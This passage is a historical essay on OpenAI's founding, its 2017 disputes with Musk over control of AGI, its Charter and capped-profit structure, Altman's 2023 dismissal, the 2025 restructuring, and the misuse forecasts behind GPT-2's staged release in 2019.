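The other was cyberdefence. The authors expected breaking into computers to be an early use of AI and wanted AI methods that could defend against it. This was the most practical form of Altman's idea that good AIs would stop bad ones. But a program that finds weaknesses in software for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker, so the project again raised the question of what to publish.

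The remaining projects were a program that could win programming competitions and a large simulated world where many AI agents would live and learn for a long time. OpenAI observed that a program able to write other programs would be very powerful. The list thus included both work to protect people from dangerous AI and work that would bring it closer.

### Whether OpenAI created the race it feared

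OpenAI's founders feared that careless competition would lead to disaster, and they responded by founding another competing lab. In the Armstrong model, adding teams can make an accident more likely, and so can hostility between teams, because a team that fears a rival's victory will take more risks to prevent it. Musk had this kind of fear about DeepMind.

The new lab joined the competition at once. Brockman had hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning. But Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to give the whole team "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000. In February 2016, Musk told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best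 people, or DeepMind would beat them.

The founders' reply, made in Altman's first email, was that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, so joining in did no harm and might do some good. Some evidence supports part of this. Google and Facebook had already bid against each other for DeepMind. According to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. People in the field also told Alexander that several teams were already rushing ahead, and he wondered whether people who wanted to be careful had founded OpenAI out of desperation.

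But even if AGI was inevitable, a new lab could make it arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to learn how to control it. OpenAI probably did speed up AI development, though mainly after 2020. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had hardly let the public use it. Google merged its AI groups to move faster only after ChatGPT came out.

The founders have a better defence on who would control AGI. They had expected Google to refuse any limit on its power, and it did refuse to give DeepMind independent oversight. Without OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic, Google might now be far ahead, with nobody outside the company able to check it. That would have been worse than a race only if a monopolist with time to be careful is more dangerous than several labs without that time.

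Competition with DeepMind soon led Musk to question OpenAI's non-profit status, the one safeguard the founders had certainly adopted. In December 2016, a year after the launch, he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He said that making the lab a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because its people felt less urgency.

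## OpenAI's fight over who would control AGI (2017–2019)

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could not yet build AI because it lacked ideas, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he thought computing power mattered more. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map, and it kept improving as researchers used more computers. Engineers at several labs had also just learned how to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips. Until then, Sutskever wrote, Google's extra computers had only let it run more experiments. Now a lab with a big cluster could run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time.

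On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk an estimate of OpenAI's computing costs, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. That upper limit was about 300 times OpenAI's 2017 income of about $33 million, most of which came from donations.

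Investors could provide that kind of money, but they would want shares, which usually carry votes. A non-profit has no owners, but if OpenAI became a company, the founders would have to decide who owned it and therefore who would control any AGI it built. By mid-July, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that the non-profit had been the right structure at first but might no longer be.

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up. The founders were now planning to get far ahead, although they had started OpenAI because they feared one company doing so.

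### The government project and the "countries plan"

On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and listed three stages: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit working on AI and hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)".

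The rest of Brockman's message is redacted in the published copy, so it is unclear whether he meant a government takeover, a contract or something looser. A government could have protected the lab from foreign spies better than a start-up could. But it would also have gained a technology that the founders thought could make its owner a dictator.

In an April 2026 New Yorker article, summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described another idea from that year. Page Hedley, an ethics adviser at OpenAI, had suggested an international body to prevent an AI arms race. Brockman instead talked about playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, for example by starting a bidding war. Hedley remembered the premise as "what if we sold it to Putin?" People inside OpenAI called the idea the "countries plan".

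Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly, but all sides end up worse off if they all do. Every government would feel it had to fund OpenAI, because otherwise it might face a rival that had. OpenAI would have made money from the kind of arms race its founders had feared.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the magazine reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting. OpenAI called that description "ridiculous" and said staff had only discussed, in general terms, how to encourage countries to cooperate. Clark later co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, and Hedley has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so neither is a neutral witness. But the reporters also reviewed documents from the time, so the plan was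 probably more than a passing remark. It is unclear whether it was related to Brockman's "government project."

### Shares and board seats

In late August 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a list of what Brockman and Sutskever were still unsure about. She thought they would let him have nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Power had to be shared after two or three years, whatever had happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.

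Temporary control may have looked fairly safe to Sutskever, who had written in July that there might be a real chance of AGI in as little as four years. Musk told Zilis that the list was "very annoying" and that they should go start a company. That month his money manager held back his usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk told him to keep holding it.

They went on negotiating in September. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares. According to The Verge, his money manager sent him a table that gave him 51.20%, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, and everyone else 15.77%. Brockman and Sutskever had proposed this division themselves, conceding him a majority. But when Brockman sent Musk a proposed table, Musk replied that they were "pushing too hard". According to OpenAI, he also said on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

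However the shares divided the money, the board would have decided what to do with AGI. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for the other three founders. Musk replied on 13 September that he should be able to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or 16 if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world.

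| Board | Musk's seats | Musk's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's proposal, 6 members | 3 | 50% |
| Musk's proposal, first 7 members | 4 | 57% |
| Musk's proposal, 12 members | 4 | 33% |
| Musk's proposal, 16 members | 4 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level and accepted that he should probably lose if everyone else on a large board opposed him. But his plan required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two directors could block an appointment. Since Musk would have had four, the board could have outgrown his majority only with his consent, and the ironclad agreement would have depended on his word. He added that good boards almost never split over an important vote. That may be true of ordinary companies, but Brockman and Sutskever were worried about the rare case of a board splitting over AGI.

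On 15 September Musk's money manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

### The email about an "AGI dictatorship"

Five days later Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He began by admitting that he and Brockman had been careless and had not thought seriously about what control would mean if OpenAI succeeded, because planning for success had "seemed so hubristic".

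They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared he would change his mind about giving up power once the company was making real progress. Musk had told them their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought that once a company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it.

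They then told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they wrote, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

The argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on whether Musk was a good man. It would apply equally to Hassabis, Altman, or Brockman and Sutskever themselves. But Brockman and Sutskever said only that a safer structure was possible, without describing one.

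Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted, and that his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk answered within ten minutes: "Guys, I've had enough." He would give no more money until they committed to staying at the non-profit, he said, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He also had a financial reason to favour it. Two days later, Zilis reported that Holden Karnofsky, whose funding organisation had already backed OpenAI, might give more if it stayed a non-profit, and that Altman had mentioned $100 million. Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and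 Sutskever, and planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

### Why Musk left

OpenAI stayed a non-profit but still needed money. In January 2018 the founders considered raising it through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital token. Altman warned Musk that the safety team had many concerns about the plan, and Musk rejected it because he thought it would ruin OpenAI's credibility.

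On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI whom Musk had hired for Tesla, advised him to attach the lab to Tesla, which could pay for it by selling self-driving cars. Karpathy added that Google could quickly copy anything OpenAI published and use it on a much larger scale. He was arguing that openness, which OpenAI's founders had presented as a defence against a monopoly, could strengthen one if the lab couldn't compete.

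According to OpenAI, Musk offered the lab an immediate budget of $1 billion if it moved into Tesla, but the lab's staff did not want to work there. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns could conflict with OpenAI's mission. Moving the whole lab into Tesla would have raised the same problem on a larger scale.

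Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest, as Fortune (2019) reported. That was true but far from complete. That November, Musk told Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind and would try to provide one through Tesla. In December he put the probability that OpenAI would matter without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%."

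### The Charter of 2018

On the day Musk predicted failure, Brockman replied with a plan. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it, OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added, writing that OpenAI would have to make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

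Much of this reappeared in the Charter that OpenAI published on 9 April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk had answered, "Sounds fine."

| Commitment in the Charter | Fear behind it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all; avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Misuse and dictatorship | Whenever OpenAI has influence over how people use AGI |
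| Put duty to humanity first and minimise conflicts of interest | Staff or investors putting profit before the public | At all times |
| Stop competing with a safer project and assist it | A race with no time for safety | When a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first |
| Stay at the cutting edge of AI | Having too little influence over AGI | At all times |
| Publish less research but share more work on safety | Misuse of published methods | When safety and security require it |

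The promise about undue concentration of power addresses the danger in the September email, but OpenAI decides how much concentration is undue. The duty to humanity has a similar gap because humanity cannot sue to enforce it, unlike the particular people to whom a company's directors owe duties.

The most unusual commitment is to stop and assist. The Armstrong model, in which care slows a team down, shows why this could help. Suppose three teams have skills of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the two weaker ones take no care. The leader can raise its care level to at most 0.1 without losing to the second team, so there is a 10% chance that the AI will be safe. If the second team withdraws, the leader only has to beat the third, so it can raise its care level to 0.5 and the chance of safety to 50%, even if the second team contributes nothing.

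OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise, and planned to work out the details in a separate agreement each time. But there is no way to measure a lab's chance of building AGI, and two labs that each think they are ahead will both wait for the other to stop. OpenAI must also judge that the rival shares its values. In 2017 OpenAI's founders had thought that Hassabis might become a dictator, so they would have found it hard to call DeepMind value-aligned. In that case, the promise would not have applied to the lab they most expected to win. It also would not help if the leading lab were careless, because OpenAI would keep racing.

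The commitment to stay at the cutting edge is in tension with this, because it meant competing in a race that Brockman had said they would not try to win by any means. OpenAI reasoned that advocating policy and safety would not be enough, and that it had to build the strongest systems to have influence.

The passage on publishing made public a view Sutskever had expressed privately in 2016. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, and it first limited publication for those reasons in 2019, with its language model GPT-2.

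### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2018 Altman was considering letting companies invest in OpenAI and get back at most 50 times their money. When he and his colleagues announced the arrangement a year later, the limit for the first investors was 100 times. OpenAI (2019) called the new business, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees would receive returns up to the cap, and the original non-profit would own any returns above it.

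TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $500 million. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. TechCrunch thought that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have served many of the same goals, and that some people could reasonably call the actual cap a limit in name only.

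OpenAI's leaders expected that if the company built AGI, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff. Nearly all of that value would then go to the non-profit, so even a high cap would guard against the outcome the founders worried about, in which one company takes a large part of the world's wealth. If OpenAI succeeded on a more ordinary scale, returns might never reach the cap.

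The non-profit's board also controlled the company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the Charter came before their own financial interests. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The draft terms of August 2018 advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it.

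These rules prevented what Brockman and Sutskever had feared in 2017, since no single person could hold absolute control while the board did its job. The rules did not provide for outside supervision of the board. The 2019 announcement did not include dictatorship in its list of harms that worried OpenAI's leaders: machines pursuing badly specified goals, malicious people, and an economy that grows out of control without improving lives.

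OpenAI appears to have edited the announcement later. Its website lists Zilis as a 2019 board member, but TechCrunch's report from the time and the draft Altman sent Musk both list Sue Yoon instead.

### The board fires Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. His distrust of Altman went back at least to the September 2017 email.

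ChatGPT also set off a rush of funding that Sutskever could not control and that strengthened Altman, according to excerpts from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as summarised by Fortune (2025). Helen Toner, another of the four directors, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. ChatGPT might not have been dangerous enough to fall under the release clause Altman proposed in 2015, but a rule like that would at least have required someone to ask the directors first.

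More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. According to press reports, the remaining directors asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would merge with OpenAI, and he declined. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted against him, lost their seats on the board.

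Musk had argued in 2017 that the staff's greatest power was their ability to leave, and Brockman and Sutskever had replied that a company close to AGI would matter more than the people in it. Musk was right, because although the board controlled the company on paper, it would have had little left to control without the researchers and Microsoft's computers. The employees also had money at stake, since they expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many may also have thought the directors had handled the dismissal badly, because they never gave staff a full explanation.

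The danger described in the 2017 email was a leader whom nobody could remove. OpenAI's directors did remove Sam Altman, but most of the staff demanded him back. Directors who dismiss a chief executive need enough evidence and staff trust, as well as the legal power, to keep their own positions.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware became involved. In May 2025 the board decided that the non-profit would keep control after all. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit would own a large part of it (OpenAI, 2025).

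The change took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft held about 27%. The change also removed the cap, so an investor whose $10 million stake earned $1.5 billion would now keep it all.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost from this depends on how successful the company becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $500 billion, the old non-profit would have received nothing, while a 26% stake is worth $130 billion. If it were worth $10 trillion, the kind of extreme case the cap was meant for, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion on the public's behalf, against $2.6 trillion now. The Foundation can also get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.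 In the near future the Foundation is richer, and it has committed to spend $25 billion on health and other causes.

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. But when the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, and directors who approve a decision on the company's board are unlikely to overrule it on the Foundation's.

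OpenAI also gave up part of its control over when Microsoft's rights to new models would end. Its earlier agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when it had built AGI. The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI, and it extended Microsoft's rights until 2032, including rights to models built after AGI. The panel prevents OpenAI from declaring AGI just to escape the contract. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, can now keep using the technology after the point when the founders had wanted different rules to apply.

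### The promises in 2026

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, but its leaders had begun to describe their commitments differently. On 26 April, the day before the trial of Musk's lawsuit began, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*. He wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or power would be decentralised among people, and that the second was much better. He wanted the key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not only by AI labs. In June OpenAI (2026) based its public policy agenda on the same principles.

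The fear of concentrated power is therefore still prominent, and Altman stated it more plainly than the Charter does. But the principles contain nothing equivalent to the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not commit OpenAI to stop competing. He didn't mention the Charter or say whether its promise still held.

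Altman's fifth principle, adaptability, makes every promise less certain. The Decoder pointed out that it explicitly lets OpenAI change course. Altman argued that nobody can plan well for such an unpredictable technology without revising earlier positions, and he promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. Revising a forecast is sensible, but a promise to stop competing has to hold when a company would most like to revise it.

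OpenAI had also shortened the mission statement it gives the American tax authorities, and the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The remaining sentence, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is close to the mission in the Charter, which dealt with safety separately, so the omission is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Fear as a cover for ambition

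Karen Hao has made the most developed case that OpenAI's mission serves its leaders' ambitions. She began reporting on AI in 2018 and, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI. In *Empire of AI*, she allows that the mission may have begun as sincere idealism but argues that it became a formula for gathering power. In her account, the mission attracts talented people to a great cause, justifies collecting money and dismissing regulation, and is vague enough for leaders to reinterpret whenever they need to.

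Brockman's email of January 2018 fits this description well. He called the moral high ground a tool, and expected OpenAI's mission to become "a superpower as AGI grows near". He said that keeping the high ground required, among other things, trying to remain a non-profit. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. If the New Yorker's account is right, the countries plan went further and would have made money directly from governments' fear.

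Brockman's private notes from 2017 also show personal ambition. Near his question about what would take him to $1 billion, he wrote that this was the only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would choose. But in November he wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. If Brockman had used the mission only as a cover, he would have had no reason to argue with himself about this in private.

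The September email shows a similar mixture of fear and self-interest. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. Greed had at first made them less worried about a dictatorship. But they then raised the danger when doing so could lose them their main donor and, as they noted, both of their partners. Taking that risk is better evidence of real fear than anything in the Charter, which OpenAI could publish without giving anything up. It isn't proof, because warning about a dictatorship also protected their own influence over the company.

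The private messages are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that the founders did not believe their own warnings. Zilis texted Musk in early 2018 that a good future was very unlikely unless somebody slowed Hassabis down, and Musk wrote that December that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. Neither of them was raising money, and if the warnings were insincere, they should have faded when no recruit or donor was listening.

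Hao's argument still holds, because a mission can gather power for people who believe in it. Sincere fear may even make the problem worse, since a founder who thinks a rival will enslave the world has a reason never to give up control, while one who only wants money can settle for a large sum. Each of the founders saw the danger of dictatorship most clearly in someone else. Musk worried about Hassabis while asking for a majority of the votes himself, and Brockman and Sutskever worried about Musk only after offering him most of the shares.

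Altman's case is harder to judge. He told Musk in 2018 that he would probably take no shares so that he could be "completely unconflicted", and in 2022 that he had never had any. Giving up so much money suggests that getting rich was not his main aim. But it is weak evidence about whether he wanted power, which Brockman and Sutskever had asked him about.

In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. According to Fortune, Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Musk started xAI the next month.

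## Misuse forecasts and the staged release of GPT-2 (2017–2019)

While OpenAI's founders argued in 2017 over who would control AGI, some of its staff were studying how people might misuse AI that fell short of AGI. On 19 and 20 February that year, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI attended a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. The participants included specialists in cybersecurity, drones and autonomous weapons, three DeepMind researchers, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical.

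The resulting paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out a year later. Its 26 authors included Amodei, Clark and Michael Page from OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Altman. The paper considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and only harm that people used AI to cause on purpose. It left out accidents, careless races between labs, and concentration of power, although some people at the workshop thought concentration of power was the greatest threat from AI.

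### Why AI would help attackers

Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many victims and deceiving each one well. In spear phishing, a criminal researches one person, then writes to them posing as a friend or colleague. If the research takes an hour, he can approach about 2,000 people a year. Ordinary phishing reaches millions, but with a crude message that few believe. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off, because a program that can research one victim can research a million for little more than the cost of the computing.

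*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that existing kinds of attack would expand. More people would be able to carry them out, attacks would happen more often, and attackers would pursue targets that had not been worth the effort before. Some people might also become more willing to attack if a machine kept them anonymous and far from the victim.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted new kinds of attack. A program might imitate a particular person's voice or steer thousands of small drones at once, which no human team could do by hand. Defenders who relied on AI would introduce new weaknesses, since a few altered pixels can make a driverless car misread a stop sign. The paper forecast that the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

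They illustrated this with short stories from three areas of security:

- **Digital.** A woman who manages a building's security robot sees a Facebook advertisement for model trains. A program has worked out from her online profile that she will like it. She opens the brochure, and malware hidden in it steals her password for the robot.
- **Physical.** An assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the make that a German ministry uses. The robot follows the ministry's own machines inside and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, then explodes. Investigators trace it to a cash sale in Potsdam and get no further.
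- **Political.** A man angry about corruption writes rants online and orders smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. A government system flags him as a threat, and a policeman comes to his office, telling him he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

The policeman's figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that is wrong about one person in a thousand would flag 50,000 innocent people in a country of 50 million.

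"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" presented these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and cited little evidence of real attacks. It identified no publicly documented case of criminals or states using AI in a cyberattack. Its best evidence came from security researchers, such as a team at the firm ZeroFox that had built a program to write personalised tweets and got many people to click on its links. Machine-written phishing and fraud with cloned voices have since become common, but the scenario in which a cleaning robot kills a minister is not known to have happened.

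### What to publish

Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations. Policymakers should work with technical researchers, researchers should take misuse seriously when they choose their work, the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. They were more tentative about publication, and listed ideas for others to investigate:

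- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before they publish it.
- A lab could let people use a system on its own computers without giving them the system itself, which the authors called "central access licensing".
- Labs could share dangerous results only with organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treated openness as a matter of degree. A rough description of a system helps only experts, while a trained model with a tutorial helps almost anyone, so a lab can raise the skill an attacker needs by publishing less. But publishing less also slows legitimate research. The report said that restricting code probably would not stop a rich and determined attacker, who could steal it. It also warned that a lab might use the fear of misuse as an excuse to protect its commercial position, and it called for any lab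 that published less to explain why publicly. Within a year, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and published its reasons, and critics accused it of using the fear of misuse as such an excuse.

### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could write whole articles by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did badly on technical subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

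In the announcement, OpenAI warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. These dangers were much smaller than those that had led to OpenAI's founding. Still, citing the passage on publishing in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI withheld the full model, its training code and its training data, and published a paper and a small version instead. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences.

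GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected these figures.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
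| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

In March OpenAI discussed publication with other organisations at an event it held with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group. In May it released the second model and text samples from all four models, so that others could study how to detect such text. It judged that many groups could already train a model of that size. In June Clark testified to Congress about synthetic media. In August OpenAI released the third model with a report and a standard contract for sharing models privately. It released the full model in November.

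"Staged release" means publishing a model in steps, smallest version first, while watching for misuse. In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents the February release as the first stage of the process, which makes the plan look more settled than it was. Brundage had joined OpenAI by the time it was published.

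### How convincing the text was

Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 for OpenAI and had access to the larger models before the public did. Cornell University tested whether people believed its text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text it had generated, and the University of Oregon studied bias in the model.

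OpenAI reported in August that, in an early Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had first selected the better GPT-2 articles. For a later survey, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain dropped this selection step. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger models. Each story began with the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into the scores in the table.

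The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed mistakes but still rated the story credible because it seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. The survey used one news story and readers recruited online, so it is weak evidence about propaganda in general.

OpenAI treated the small gap in credibility between the August model and the full model as a reason to release the full model. This is reasonable for one decision, but a lab that always compares a new model with the last one it released can take a large risk in small steps. The larger increase in credibility had come with the August model, which OpenAI released in the same post where it said Cornell's results made it more cautious.

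### How well anyone could detect it

OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of words. When GPT-2's word choices were unrestricted, the detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model but only 74% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. By November OpenAI had a better detector, based on another language model, that identified the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. It was less reliable on passages shorter than about 70 words, which include most social media posts.

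OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of them but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of this text, though it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. The researchers argued that Grover could still help, because if it flagged even 1–2% of one group's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect the group of using a language model.

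### The misuse OpenAI found

By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had watched public forums known for disinformation and organised hatred. They found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted it, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea.

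This is good evidence that amateurs were not yet misusing GPT-2 on a large scale. It is weak evidence about states and skilled criminals, who don't usually discuss their plans on public forums. OpenAI admitted that it could not monitor such groups well and knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

The partners' evidence had a different limitation, because they were not fully independent of OpenAI. Its standard contract required them to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication, though only on safety grounds. The partners did publish unwelcome results, such as Middlebury's findings on propaganda. But researchers who need a lab's permission to see its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral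 "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

### Hype, reproducibility and rehearsal

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language specialists had reacted mostly badly to the decision, complaining that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get attention. In a Twitter post to Clark that Packt Hub reprinted, Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing it. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless labs considered how people might misuse their models.

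The critics were right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but they were wrong that it was nothing special. Although it was an enlarged version of OpenAI's previous model, it set records on several language tests without being trained for them, and the same method at a larger scale later produced ChatGPT.

OpenAI's motive is harder to judge. Publicity was useful to OpenAI, which invited job applications in the announcement and a month later launched the capped-profit company through which it meant to raise billions. It also gave up little by waiting nine months to release a model it was not selling. But Amodei, Clark and Brundage had all warned about automated disinformation a year before, when they had no such model to promote, and Sutskever had told his co-founders in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open. The fear was therefore probably real, even if OpenAI also welcomed the attention.

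The complaint about reproducibility was fair only from February to November, when researchers outside the partner institutions could not test OpenAI's results on the full model unless they trained one themselves. OpenAI eventually published the model and its code, but its own timeline lists the release of only part of the training data.

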